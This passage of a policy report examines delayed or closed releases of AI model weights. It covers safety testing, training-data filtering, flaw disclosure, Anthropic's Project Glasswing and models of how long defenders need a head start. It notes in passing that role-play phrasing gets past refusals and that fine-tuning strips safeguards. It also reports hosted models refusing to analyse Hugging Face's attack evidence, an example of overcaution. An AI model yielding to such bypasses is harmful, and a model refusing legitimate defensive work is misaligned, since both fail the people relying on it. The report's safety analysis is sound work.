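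METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed OpenAI's method and made 17 recommendations, of which OpenAI adopted nine. For example, METR wanted to know how often the model failed because it refused and how often because it lacked the ability, and OpenAI published results that helped to separate the two. METR believes OpenAI at least partly addressed all six recommendations that METR considered urgent. But OpenAI would consider only suggestions it could carry out within 14 business days, and it did not ask METR whether publishing the weights was a good idea.

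METR's main remaining concern was that OpenAI would not publish the scores that count as High. OpenAI told METR that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology but did not share them or explain how it had chosen them. Outsiders can therefore examine what OpenAI measured, but they can't check whether a company with stricter limits would have withheld the model after seeing the same results.

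METR also lacked the freedom to publish unwelcome findings on its own authority, which gives a security researcher leverage over a vendor. It worked under a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish its review. At OpenAI's request, it removed one reference to a confidential draft, though it says its conclusions did not change.

### Inkling's tests

Thinking Machines Lab published Inkling's weights on 15 July 2026, the day it launched the model, so it had no public hosted period to learn from. It offered a preview of the smaller Inkling-Small but withheld the weights pending further testing, according to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026).

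The company created versions of Inkling with refusals suppressed and tested them for knowledge of weapons and hacking and the ability to apply it. It also tested the model with harmful requests in 17 languages and in text, images and sound, since a safeguard that works on typed requests may fail on spoken ones. Among the outside testers, FAR.AI looked for dangerous knowledge and skills, Apollo Research looked for deception and sabotage, Scale AI tested for general misuse, and Handshake AI examined how the model treated vulnerable users.

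Thinking Machines judged the added risk immaterial, but its *Inkling Model Card* (2026) reports that in tests the model sometimes complied with harmful requests when users presented them as role-play or phrased them indirectly. The card advises businesses that use Inkling to add their own filters instead of relying on refusals alone. This is good advice for businesses, but an attacker using the model won't add filters.

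The card also includes scores from FORTRESS, a test of how models handle hostile and harmless requests. On the hostile requests, Inkling scored 78.0%, compared with 54.1% for Kimi K2.5, 36.0% for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 96.0% for the closed model Claude Fable 5. These differences matter to a company choosing a model for its customers, but the card has no scores for the versions with refusals suppressed.

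The existing open models used as a baseline for comparison had also improved quickly since gpt-oss. By July 2026, according to The Decoder's *Ex-OpenAI CTO Murati's Thinking Machines drops Inkling, a 975B parameter model*, Inkling scored 41 on Artificial Analysis's index of general ability and gpt-oss-120b scored 24. The index does not measure danger, but a gap that wide after less than a year supports Wallace and colleagues' advice that developers consider the absolute level of risk as well as the risk each release adds.

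### Refusals and missing knowledge

A developer that finds something alarming in its tests can try to change the model. Training it to refuse more requests is relatively quick, so it may fit into a short closed period. However, *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports, from a review of earlier work, that people could consistently undo such safeguards within several hundred steps of further training or fewer, where a step is one small adjustment of the weights. Refusal training mostly leaves the dangerous knowledge in the model and changes whether the model will use it.

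O'Brien and colleagues tried to keep a model from learning dangerous biology by removing text about it from the training data. *Deep Ignorance*, the research group EleutherAI's own account of the project, gives the intuition that a model that does not know how to make a bomb is unlikely to help with one, even if it never refuses.

To test this, the team trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on about 550 billion tokens, or pieces of words. They trained one model on the complete data. For the most strictly filtered model, they removed every document flagged as suspect using a list of technical terms, which was 8.42% of the documents in the main training set. For another, they used a small AI classifier to keep some harmless documents from being removed in the final stage of training. Even with the classifier, filtering used less than 1% of the computing needed to train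 the model.

It was hard to measure how little the filtered models knew about biological weapons. The standard multiple-choice test covers facts that are related to such weapons but harmless in themselves. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest of the four answers would score 46%, when guessing should give 25%. They therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone, and added a version of the test in which the model could not compare the answers. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance. Filtering did not reduce their performance on unrelated subjects.

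The team then tried to teach the models the material filtered out of their training data. The models withstood up to 10,000 steps of training on about 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times as much as the best safeguards added after training could withstand. Further training on unrelated text did not bring the knowledge back either, although it quickly weakened one of the other safeguards. This matters for open models because honest users often fine-tune them and can remove a fragile safeguard by accident.

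The result is impressive, but each attack ran for only about 17 hours on two graphics processors, while OpenAI assumed an attacker with millions of dollars to spend. Filtering probably keeps the knowledge from casual users, but the experiment does not show how much a well-funded group would have to spend to restore it.

Filtered models can also use information that somebody else supplies. They performed well when O'Brien and colleagues gave them a passage containing the answer. Adding another safeguard reduced this, but none of the defences held against a combination of attacks. The weakness may matter less where the information is easy to find, because a person could look it up without the model. A host could even use this ability to help vetted scientists, by letting the model consult a restricted library only for them, but once the weights are public, anyone can attach their own library.

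### Does filtering work on larger models?

A later experiment suggests that data filtering may work better on larger models. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) describes removing individual tokens from the training data instead of whole documents, with medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject. A model of 1.8 billion parameters trained on the filtered data would need about 7,000 times as much computing to become as good at medicine as one trained on unfiltered data. This factor grew with the size of the model. But Inkling has 975 billion parameters, so applying the trend to today's large models requires a long extrapolation.

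OpenAI's experience with gpt-oss was less encouraging. The company roughly halved the text from several biology datasets, yet the model did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a similar OpenAI model without this reduction. O'Brien found it hard to reconcile this with the positive results from his team and another, and called for more open research.

The findings may conflict less than they appear to. Halving the number of biology papers in the training data can still leave most of the important facts in it, whereas O'Brien's team tried to remove every document on the dangerous topics. OpenAI also used a separate filter for hazardous material, but its comparison with o4-mini does not show what that filter achieved. The gpt-oss result is therefore much stronger evidence against mild reductions than against thorough filtering.

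A reader of O'Brien's post raised a more basic objection, arguing that if a model is truly intelligent and understands chemistry and biology, it should be able to work out the dangerous parts for itself. So far, the effect has grown with model size, which counts against this, but the models tested were too small to do much original reasoning. The objection is stronger for missing knowledge that follows from general principles than for facts that somebody had to discover in a laboratory.

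Attackers and defenders need many of the same hacking skills, but Thinking Machines Lab hopes that some skills help one side more than the other. Its *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers up to $50,000 in computing credits for research on open models. One suggested project is to train a model to get better at sorting reports and detecting intrusions while improving as little as possible at exploiting flaws. The announcement also describes reducing dangerous knowledge through data filtering as an open research question, so a developer cannot yet plan a release around either method.

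Even a reliable filter would be of little use to a developer that discovers a problem during the closed period, because the data has to be filtered before training and the model has already been trained on the unfiltered version. O'Brien's team needed only a day and a half to run its filter, but then had to train each model from scratch. For a leading model, that would mean repeating the most expensive part of development. A developer could discover during a three-week delay that its filter had failed, but it would probably have to wait until its next model to fix the problem.

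### Flaws that outsiders report in time

Other faults are easier to correct, and outsiders may find them first. In *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024) propose a reporting procedure modelled on the one for software. They define a flaw as unexpected behaviour outside the intent and scope of the model's design. This includes faults that are not security vulnerabilities, such as worse treatment of one group of people by a model meant to be unbiased.

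Defining a flaw in a model takes more documentation than defining a software bug. A vendor and a finder can usually agree on whether a malformed video file gives its sender control of a computer, but they may well disagree about whether a model's answer is a flaw, because everyone expects models to make some mistakes. A developer learns very little from one piece of spam that gets past a filter, but a repeatable method of getting past it is worth reporting. Cattell and colleagues want developers to write down what each model is for, and an independent panel to settle disputes.

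Once the developer accepts a report, it may have to retrain the model, change its architecture or narrow its stated purpose. The effect of these changes depends on whether people already have the weights.

| Reported flaw | Correction before publication | Copies already downloaded |
|---|---|---|
| A bug in the software that runs the model | The developer patches the software | Whoever runs the copy can install the patch |
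| A disguise that gets spam past the model | The developer retrains the model | Users have a reason to switch, if they hear of the new version |
| Worse results for one group of people | The developer retrains the model or narrows its purpose | That group depends on whoever runs the copy |
| A wording that gets past the model's refusals | The developer retrains the model or adds a filter | Anyone who wants harmful answers keeps the old version |

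A closed period is therefore most valuable for flaws that the model's user does not want to correct, because the developer will not get another chance to fix them. But the procedure may not cover the capability that made the developer hesitate. If a company advertises a model as good at finding security holes, someone who shows that it also finds them for intruders has not reported anything unexpected. An unforeseen ability to design toxins would count as a flaw, provided someone noticed it in time.

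Cattell and colleagues point out that users of a hosted model often cannot see which version they are using, and that nobody outside the company can reproduce a reported flaw once the provider has changed the model. Published weights stay available, so outsiders can keep checking claims about them for years, but attackers can also keep using them.

Late corrections also complicate testing. OpenAI ran its worst-case study on a nearly finished version of gpt-oss, which it considered close enough to the final one. Mistral's partners tested a preview of Large 4, and Mistral then published an upgraded version. A developer that retrains a model in the last week of a closed period has to either repeat the important tests or publish weights that nobody has examined in their final form.

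## Can defenders prepare for a capability before it is released?

A developer that cannot remove a dangerous capability from its model can still let defenders use the model first. Anthropic began doing this for hacking capabilities in April 2026 with Project Glasswing, the source of most public evidence on giving defenders early access. Partners used the model on hosted services, and Anthropic announced no plan to publish the model's weights. Glasswing can therefore show how much defenders repair with a head start, but not what attackers would do once they had the weights.

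### Who received Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced the programme on 7 April. Its twelve launch partners, including Anthropic itself, were mostly large American companies such as Apple, Google, Microsoft, Cisco and JPMorganChase. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), more than forty other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received the model, Claude Mythos Preview. Many partners had already been using it for several weeks.

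Anthropic attributes the model's hacking ability to its general skill at coding and reasoning. One flaw it found had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and let an attacker crash any machine running it. Landolt and colleagues note that the UK's AI Security Institute found the model was the first to complete a simulated network intrusion from start to finish.

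The partners could use the model for defensive work on their own systems and on open-source software. They accessed it through Anthropic's API or through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in credits, after which participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. It also gave $4 million to open-source security organisations.

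Glasswing had no deadline. Anthropic did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available, but it hoped to offer models of that class widely once it had safeguards that could block their most dangerous outputs. In the meantime it widened access in steps. On 2 June it added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including power, water and healthcare providers. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, had also received access.

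By August the public could use a related model, Claude Fable 5, which blocked hacking work that could help attackers as well as defenders. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) also announced that business customers could have Mythos Preview's successor scan their code. These customers receive a list of flaws and suggested patches but cannot give the model their own instructions, which makes it harder to misuse. In October Anthropic moved the Glasswing members into a permanent programme with three levels of access for vetted security professionals.

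### What the partners found

In release 150 of its Firefox browser, Mozilla fixed 271 flaws found by an early version of Mythos Preview. *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Mozilla's account of this search and an earlier one with Claude Opus 4.6, which led to 22 fixes in Firefox 148. According to The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos*, an elite human researcher could have found every flaw Mozilla had seen. Skilled attackers could therefore have found them too, though no human team would have found so many so quickly.

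Firefox is close to an ideal case for early access. Mozilla controls the code, employs a security team and sends updates directly to users, so it could patch the vulnerabilities the model found within weeks, and only the patch gap remained.

Bobby Holley, Firefox's chief technology officer, argues that a program contains a finite number of defects and that defenders can now find them all. If he is right, a single period of early access could make a program safe against later models too. But the rise from 22 flaws to 271 casts doubt on this. The two searches may have differed in scope, but the first clearly missed many flaws that a better model could find, and nobody knows how many Mythos Preview missed. Developers also keep adding code, although they can now check it with the same model before shipping it.

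About fifty partners across Glasswing found more than ten thousand flaws of high or critical severity, the top two grades, in roughly a month, according to a progress report of 22 May also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026). Cloudflare, which runs a large share of the internet's traffic services, found 400 of them. Outsiders could check very little of this because Anthropic was withholding details until vendors had issued patches and users had had time to install them.

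In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) objected that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that Anthropic was asking the public to trust it. The second objection is fairly weak, because coordinated disclosure ordinarily keeps unpatched flaws secret. His point about patches has held up better, at least for open-source software.

### Reports waiting for a maintainer

Besides giving partners access, Anthropic scanned more than a thousand open-source projects itself and reported what it found to their maintainers. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) recorded the public counts in May, and Anthropic (2026) updated them in November.

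| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects concerned | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share patched | 6% | 12% |

In May Anthropic could reasonably answer that most reports were less than ninety days old. By November the first 1,596 reports were too old for that explanation. Even if all 629 patches had been for that group, about 60% of the reports in it would still have had no known fix after more than five months. Some maintainers patch flaws without announcing it, and others may have decided that a report did not need a fix, so the true backlog is smaller, but still large.

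The main shortage is of people. Several maintainers had asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly because they needed time to write patches. By contrast, business customers scanning their own code with a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.7, patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic says they were faster largely because a company can change its own code at once, while an open-source fix usually depends on a volunteer.

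Many flaws had not reached a maintainer. By November outside security firms had confirmed 6,009 findings as real but had reported only 1,862 of them to maintainers. Anthropic had sent another 3,225 straight to maintainers without outside confirmation. The dashboard also gives a total of 37,966 "candidates", which Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines as suspected flaws that nobody has yet sorted.

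*The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) examined the records for VulnCheck about five months into the programme. Garrity found that Claude had rated 91.5% of a group of findings as high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to only 51.3%. Maintainers had fixed 18 of the flaws before Anthropic reported them. He also cites the maintainer of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, who received five reports, one of which was a genuine vulnerability. The dashboard listed 421 patched flaws, but Garrity found only 202 in Anthropic's detailed ledger.

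These problems cast more doubt on the headline totals than on the case for early access. Patching a few hundred flaws in widely used open-source programs is a real improvement. But a longer closed period would not clear the backlog if reports from the model kept arriving faster than maintainers could deal with them. Anthropic's $35 million fund for open-source security, announced in August, consists of credits for using Claude. The credits may help with writing and testing patches, but a project without an active maintainer also needs someone to decide whether a patch is right.

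### Did firms with early access do better?

The number of flaws that partners found doesn't show how many they would have found without access. Mosk (2026) tried to estimate this in a working paper, *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, by comparing public records of flaws for firms with and without access. The paper covers the twelve launch partners and IBM, which joined in May. Its main comparison group is 267 Chinese firms, which Anthropic's terms barred from using any of its models.

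Mosk compared the six months before the launch with the six months after. If both groups' disclosures would otherwise have grown at the same rate, any extra growth among the Glasswing firms measures the effect of access. Their disclosures rose by about 120% relative to the Chinese firms', or about 36 more flaws per firm each month. Disclosures of flaws that could do the most damage rose about two and a half times. When Mosk repeated the calculation with a pretend launch a year earlier, he found no effect.

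Chinese firms are an imperfect comparison because they are mostly smaller, use different AI tools and must report flaws to a government ministry within two days. Mosk found no sign that Chinese disclosure practice changed around the launch, but he also compared the Glasswing firms with 26 large companies outside China. That comparison stops in May, before any of the 26 could have joined the expanded programme. It shows an increase of only about 40%, with much weaker statistical support.

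The shorter period may explain much of the difference. The increase relative to the Chinese firms was also only about 27% in the first month of access and 68% in the second, and it grew after that. So early access probably did raise disclosures, but 120% is an uncertain estimate of how much.

It is also uncertain how much of the increase came from Mythos Preview, because outsiders found many of the extra flaws. Before the launch, the average Glasswing firm published about four internally found flaws a month. Afterwards it published 32, as one would expect if its staff had a much better tool. This rise accounts for only about a third of the total increase, though the true share is probably higher because some internal finds carry no credit. Reports from outsiders roughly tripled, mostly from people with no recorded finds in 2024, and independent researchers did not have Mythos Preview. Part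 of the increase may therefore reflect public AI tools and greater interest in these companies' products.

The extra work does not seem to have slowed repairs. Mosk measured how long vendors took to fix flaws reported through the Zero Day Initiative and could rule out a slowdown of more than about 13% at the Glasswing firms. Linux distributions still delivered fixes for these firms' flaws in a median of one day. But both measures include only flaws that have been fixed and made public, so they would miss a growing private backlog. Mosk notes that partners found ten thousand serious flaws in the first month, while his thirteen firms made about 470 extra disclosures a month. The two figures cover different groups, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that many flaws were still in such a backlog.

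### Fewer attacks, or more harmless discoveries?

Mosk found no change in the number of the Glasswing firms' zero-days, the flaws that attackers were already exploiting at disclosure. Zero-days did fall as a share of those firms' flaws, by about 70% relative to the Chinese firms and about 60% relative to the other large firms.

Suppose a company publishes 100 flaws in a year and attackers are already using two of them. The next year it searches its code with a better model and publishes 200, again with two under attack. The share of flaws under attack has halved, but the company's customers have suffered just as many attacks. Mosk calls this dilution, and it explains his result.

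The finding is still useful because publishing so many additional flaws could have given attackers new targets, and Mosk found no evidence that it did, at least within three months. The model mostly found flaws that attackers were not using. Some of them might have become zero-days later, so the patches may have prevented attacks that will never be recorded. Attackers had probably prepared most of the zero-days of mid-2026 before Glasswing began, so any reduction would take time to appear. With only about four zero-days a month across all thirteen firms, even a large fall would be hard to detect after half a year.

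Glasswing also changed where outsiders looked for flaws. Many independent researchers earn bounties by reporting flaws to large vendors, and they now had to compete with those vendors' own use of Mythos Preview. Mosk estimates that after the launch, a researcher who had worked only on Glasswing firms' code reported 57% fewer flaws there and about two and a half times as many in other non-Chinese firms' code. This shift could spread some of the benefit to companies without access. But the amounts are small. The most affected researchers reported about one fewer flaw every two years in Glasswing firms' code, and part of that decline may continue a trend from before the launch.

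Mosk's study is evidence that large software companies with early access can find and publish more flaws without obviously falling behind on repairs. It cannot show that hospitals and households were safer as a result, because Mosk had no data on whether users installed the patches. Anthropic also chose companies that were unusually able to benefit from early access.

### Defenders who had to wait

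In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced defensive tools. Glasswing then had about two hundred members. Choosing makers of widely used software as members was sensible, because one patch to Windows or Linux protects many people who never see the model. But that choice does little for a hospital's own scheduling program or a water company's old control system, which those makers will not check.

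Nationality also affects who benefits. Anthropic excluded Chinese and Russian firms, but people in many countries use Lenovo laptops and TP-Link routers. Mosk notes that attackers mostly exploit Chinese products by taking over routers and cameras and adding them to networks of infected devices. Criminals can use these networks against anyone, so leaving the products unpatched also endangers people who don't own them. Giving the manufacturers the model would have carried risks, but Anthropic could still report flaws to them, as it does to open-source projects.

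A simple calculation from Commey shows how waiting can disadvantage defenders outside the programme. The model's baseline assumes, without measured data, that a well-resourced adversary needs 1.05 years on average to obtain an adequate substitute and an ordinary defender needs 1.43 years. After one year of restriction, the adversary would have about a 39% chance of still lacking a substitute, and the defender about 50%. An immediate release would therefore have added more to the defender's expected capability at that date than to the adversary's. It would have added most to that of amateur attackers, who have almost no other way to get a comparable model, so whether the delay is worthwhile depends heavily on how much damage amateurs could do.

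Hugging Face met a different obstacle in July 2026, when hosted models refused to analyse evidence from an attack on its systems. The company instead analysed it with an open-weight model on its own machines. Records of an attack contain the attacker's commands and code, so a filter may be unable to distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Running the model locally also let Hugging Face avoid sending sensitive evidence to another company.

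This is good evidence that safeguards on hosted models can fail defenders when they most need help. A vetted-access programme could solve the problem for organisations that join in advance, but a company in the middle of an attack has no time to apply. The case for publishing more dangerous weights is weaker, because the model that Hugging Face used was already public and was good enough. Defenders investigating an attack may need a capable model without restrictions more than the best model available.

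### Adaptation buffers

In *Nonproliferation Is the Wrong Approach to AI Misuse* (2025), AI policy researcher Helen Toner makes the general argument for preparing defenders. The first developer to reach a new capability usually spends a great deal of money, but others can then reach it more cheaply, until almost anyone can. Toner calls the time between a capability's first demonstration and its wide availability an adaptation buffer. She argues that governments should use this time to make society more resilient, because permanently stopping the spread would require increasingly intrusive controls as the capability became cheaper.

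A closed period uses part of this buffer, but the developer does not control how long the buffer lasts. Anthropic could keep Mythos Preview's weights private indefinitely, but it expected many other companies to have comparable models within six to twelve months of June 2026. Downloadable models were still considerably behind that summer. Mosk reports that in an American government test of writing exploits, Mythos Preview scored 57.2 and Z.AI's open-weight GLM-5.2 scored 21.4. Defenders can use such comparisons to judge how much time remains, but one new release could shorten it abruptly.

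*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), by Jamie Bernardi, Gabriel Mukobi, Hilary Greaves and colleagues, describes what people could do with the time gained by a delay. The paper defines adaptation as reducing the harm expected from a capability once it has spread to a given extent. It distinguishes measures that avoid a harmful use, defend against it as it happens, or remedy its effects. For ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, the police might deter the criminals, a patch might keep them out, and a backup might let a hospital restore its records.

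This framework covers more than patches, which is useful because a backup helps even against a flaw nobody has found. But this breadth makes failure harder to see. When a vendor misses a disclosure deadline, everyone knows who is late, whereas if a country is still unprepared for a new capability after six months, the responsibility may lie with thousands of organisations, many of which never knew the buffer had begun. An early warning is therefore much more useful when somebody has the authority and money to act on it.

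### Updating the checks on DNA orders

In one case from biology, researchers repaired a defence before publishing a weakness in it. Companies that make DNA to order can use software to check whether an order is for something dangerous, such as part of a toxin. Researchers at Microsoft and elsewhere found that AI tools for designing proteins could produce altered versions of dangerous proteins that the software sometimes failed to recognise. They worked only on computers and did not make the proteins.

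The researchers discovered the problem in 2023 and privately told the developers of screening software and others responsible for biosecurity. Several developers then updated their products, which caught considerably more of the altered sequences, though not all of them. Bruce Wittmann, Tessa Alexanian, Craig Bartling and colleagues published the findings in October 2025 as *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* in *Science*. They left the most sensitive data and methods out of the paper and arranged for an independent biosecurity organisation to decide who could see them.

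This case is closer to ordinary coordinated disclosure than to a delayed model release. The design tools were already public, so the researchers withheld knowledge of a particular weakness rather than a capability. They could identify who had to fix it, and those people could test whether the fix worked. The patch gap was also manageable, because a DNA company that updates its software checks every later order with the new version.

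If an AI developer's tests revealed a similar weakness in screening, it could follow this example during a closed period and tell the screening companies what their software missed, without giving them the model. But the repair would protect only one step on the way to a biological weapon, ordering DNA, and only where suppliers screen their orders. It would not prevent harmful biological work that needs no ordered DNA. Vaccines, treatments and better disease surveillance would protect against more kinds of attack, but they take years to develop and put in place, so defenders could do little more than start some of that work in a closed period of a few months.

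### What would count as a patch for fraud or persuasion?

Institutions can intervene at some points in a fraud. In its May report, Anthropic described a criminal who took over a bank customer's email account and made fake phone calls to try to get a $1.5 million transfer. Mythos Preview helped the bank detect the fraud and stop the payment. The caller may well have been convincing, but the bank could prevent the loss because the money had to pass through it.

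If banks knew in advance that a model could imitate voices well, they could stop accepting a voice as proof of identity before its release. They could also call customers back on a known number before sending a large sum, or hold unusual payments for a day. Unlike a patch, these measures would keep taking up time after the bank introduced them, since honest customers would wait longer and staff would make more calls. Criminals could also get around them by seeking smaller payments or cash. A closed period might be long enough for a few large banks to change their procedures, but families would need their own ways to check whether a call from a relative in trouble is real.

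Political persuasion is harder still to prepare for, because there is often no equivalent of the bank. A model that writes unusually persuasive messages exploits people's willingness to be persuaded, which they also need in order to learn from good arguments. Readers may learn from a label that a machine wrote a message, but the message can still persuade them, and anyone running the weights privately can leave the label off.

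Defenders can prepare for more specific forms of manipulation. Election officials can set up a trusted place to check where and when to vote, and social networks can improve their detection of fake accounts. Neither measure protects a voter from a persuasive message that a real person copies from a model and sends to a friend. It is also hard to tell when such preparation is complete. A software company can count how many computers have installed its patch, and a screening company can test its software again, but a developer has no comparable way to measure whether the public is ready for a more persuasive model.

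## How long should a closed period last, and what should end it?

Defenders preparing for a hacking model can count the flaws they have patched, so they can at least try to calculate how long a head start they need. Two papers from 2026 attempt this. Landolt and colleagues estimate a window of 24 weeks for Claude Mythos Preview in their main calculation. Commey's formula shows how far substitutes limit what a delay can achieve, however long it lasts.

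### If attackers have to wait

The game in Landolt and colleagues has three players: a laboratory, a defender and an attacker. The laboratory moves first by announcing how many weeks the defender will have its new model before the attacker does. It can also release the model to both at once or withhold it from both. The defender and the attacker then compete over a few software flaws for 48 weeks. The laboratory can predict how they will play, so it chooses the option with the best result, counting the damage to the defender and its own losses from delay.

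Each week, each side attempts one step on one flaw. The attacker has two steps: finding the flaw and writing an exploit. He can then use the exploit every week until the game ends. Once a patch is out, he can work backwards from it instead. The defender has four steps: finding the flaw, then writing, testing and shipping a patch. Users then install the patch at a steady rate over nine weeks, a figure based on industry data on repair times. An attack does less damage as more users install the patch.

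A better model makes each step more likely to succeed in a given week. With Mythos Preview, the estimated chance of completing an exploit in a week is 26%, so this step takes about four weeks on average. With Claude Opus 4.6, the previous model in the comparison, the chance is 14% and the average is about seven weeks. The table shows average times for a single flaw, calculated from these weekly estimates, and excludes exploits built from patches.

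| Who has which model | Exploit ready | Patch shipped | Patch fully installed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both sides have Opus 4.6 | Week 12 | Week 13 | Week 22 |
| Both sides have Mythos Preview | Week 7 | Week 10 | Week 19 |
| Only the defender has Mythos Preview | Week 12 | Week 10 | Week 19 |

If both sides get the better model, the patch ships three weeks sooner, but the exploit is ready almost five weeks sooner. Users still take nine weeks to install the patch, so the attacker has slightly longer to do damage than before. If only the defender gets the better model, the patch usually ships before the exploit is ready.

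The full game gives a similar result. When both sides move from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview, the frequency of attacks rises from 0.27 to 0.34, while the defender's total loss falls only slightly, from 13.79 to 13.22 units. One unit is a week's damage from an exploit that nobody has patched against. If the defender has Mythos Preview but the attacker stays on Opus 4.6, the loss falls to 9.47 units and the frequency of attacks to 0.26.

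### Where the 24 weeks come from

For the move from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, the laboratory's best option is to give the defender the model about 24 weeks before public release. Compared with immediate public release, this reduces damage to the defender by 3.48 units and lowers the frequency of attacks from 0.34 to 0.27. Withholding the model from everyone is worse, because the defender, like the attacker, then has only the older model.

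The 24-week window is for a game with two flaws, and the best window with one flaw is 12 weeks. Each side can attempt only one step a week, so a second flaw roughly doubles the defender's work. A real software company has many engineers working at once and may have thousands of flaws to fix, but Landolt and colleagues could not calculate games with more than three flaws. So neither figure can be directly used as a schedule for a company such as Microsoft.

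How long a closed period should last also depends on what delay costs the laboratory. Landolt and colleagues had no public data on this, so they tried a range of costs and settled on 0.05 units a week, which falls in the part of the range where the laboratory has a real choice to make. A higher cost shortens the closed period, and a high enough cost eliminates it.

Nobody has measured how often each step succeeds in a week, either. Landolt and colleagues had GPT-5.1 play five experts, including a malware analyst and a compliance officer, and estimate the rates from benchmark results and the developers' own reports. When they varied the estimates to reflect disagreements among the five, early access for defenders remained the best choice in 95% of trials for Mythos Preview and in at least 80% for each earlier model. In the Mythos trials, which used a single flaw, the best window was usually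 9 to 15 weeks. But the five roles probably share many of the model's mistakes, so the true uncertainty is likely to be wider.

Landolt and colleagues warn against treating the result as a precise duration. Their finding that defenders benefit from having the better model first is more reliable, because it depends mainly on patching taking more steps than attacking. But the finding also depends on the attacker continuing to use the old model until the laboratory releases the new one. Landolt and colleagues leave competition between laboratories to future work.

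### If attackers can look elsewhere

Commey drops that assumption. Selected defenders receive the model on day 0 and start deploying protection, while sophisticated adversaries start looking for a substitute for the model. The defenders get a head start only if they finish deploying protection before the adversaries find a substitute and before the developer publishes the weights.

Commey assumes that each side has a constant chance of finishing at any moment, however long it has already been trying. Defenders finish at a rate of μ per year and adversaries at a rate of λ per year. In the paper's illustrative figures, μ is 2.5, so defenders take about five months on average, and λ is 0.95, so adversaries take a little over a year.

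The chance that defenders are still working at time *t* is e^(−μt), and the chance that adversaries still lack a substitute is e^(−λt). For the defenders to win the race at that moment, both must be true and the defenders must then finish, which they do at rate μ. Adding up these chances from day 0 to the release date τ gives the probability of a head start:

P = μ/(μ+λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ+λ)τ))

The fraction μ/(μ+λ) is the chance that the defenders would finish first if the developer never published. The part in brackets is the chance that either side has finished by the release date. For a ninety-day window, τ is 90/365, or about 0.25 years. The fraction is 2.5/3.45, or 0.72, and the part in brackets is 0.57, so the defenders' chance of a head start is about 0.42.

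The table below applies the formula to several real and proposed waits. Of these, Z.AI's wait for GLM-5.3 is the closest to a defender-first window with a fixed length. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the company announced on 14 August 2026 that it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safety controls. Only selected security partners would get the model's full access tier during that time. The other waits had different purposes, so the table uses only their lengths.

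| Closed period | Illustrative rates (μ = 2.5, λ = 0.95) | Faster substitution (μ = 2.5, λ = 4) | Faster substitution, slower defenders (μ = 0.5, λ = 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 days (Kimi K3) | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| 14 days (GLM-5.3) | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| 90 days (Project Zero's deadline) | 0.42 | 0.31 | 0.07 |
| 168 days (Landolt and colleagues) | 0.58 | 0.37 | 0.10 |
| 264 days (GPT-2) | 0.66 | 0.38 | 0.11 |
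| No release date | 0.72 | 0.38 | 0.11 |

When adversaries need three months on average instead of a year, the result for an eleven-day window hardly changes, because neither side is likely to finish that soon. But extending the window from 90 days to 264 adds only 0.07 to the defenders' chance, compared with 0.25 when adversaries need a year. If adversaries need three months and defenders need two years, even an unlimited delay gives the defenders only about one chance in nine. In that case, faster patching would help far more than a later release date.

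A longer closed period protects defenders from early publication but not from substitutes. With ninety days and the original rates, the developer has a 0.43 chance of publishing before either side has finished, and the adversaries have a 0.16 chance of finishing first. With 264 days, the chance that publication comes first falls to 0.08, but the chance that the adversaries finish first rises to 0.25.

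The formula probably overstates how well short windows work. It assumes defenders finish at a constant rate, which gives them some chance of finishing on the first day, but real patches take time to write, test and install. The formula also describes one representative deployment, so a result of 0.42 does not mean that 42% of systems would be protected. Commey leaves out patches that fail and partners who leak the model. A constant rate is also unrealistic for adversaries, because a rival that publishes a comparable model gives all of them a substitute on the same day.

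### Is a closed period better than the alternatives?

Delay has drawbacks, so a good chance of a head start does not by itself justify a closed period. Commey therefore compares four policies: keeping the model under controlled access, giving defenders a window before publication, publishing immediately with safeguards, and publishing immediately with few restrictions. Commey scores each policy by the benefits of access minus the harm, including lasting losses from weights that nobody can recall. In Commey's analysis, sophisticated adversaries remove the safeguards, but the safeguards still deter many amateurs.

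With the illustrative figures, the best policy is a defender-first window of 1.72 years, which scores −1.07. Publishing immediately with safeguards scores −1.11, followed by controlled access at −1.46 and publication with few restrictions at −1.96. Commey advises against treating 1.72 years as a recommendation, because the calculation allowed no window longer than two years and the answer is close to that limit. By 1.72 years, the chance of a head start would have almost reached its maximum. Much of the benefit of waiting that long comes from delaying both misuse by amateurs and the lasting losses from publication.

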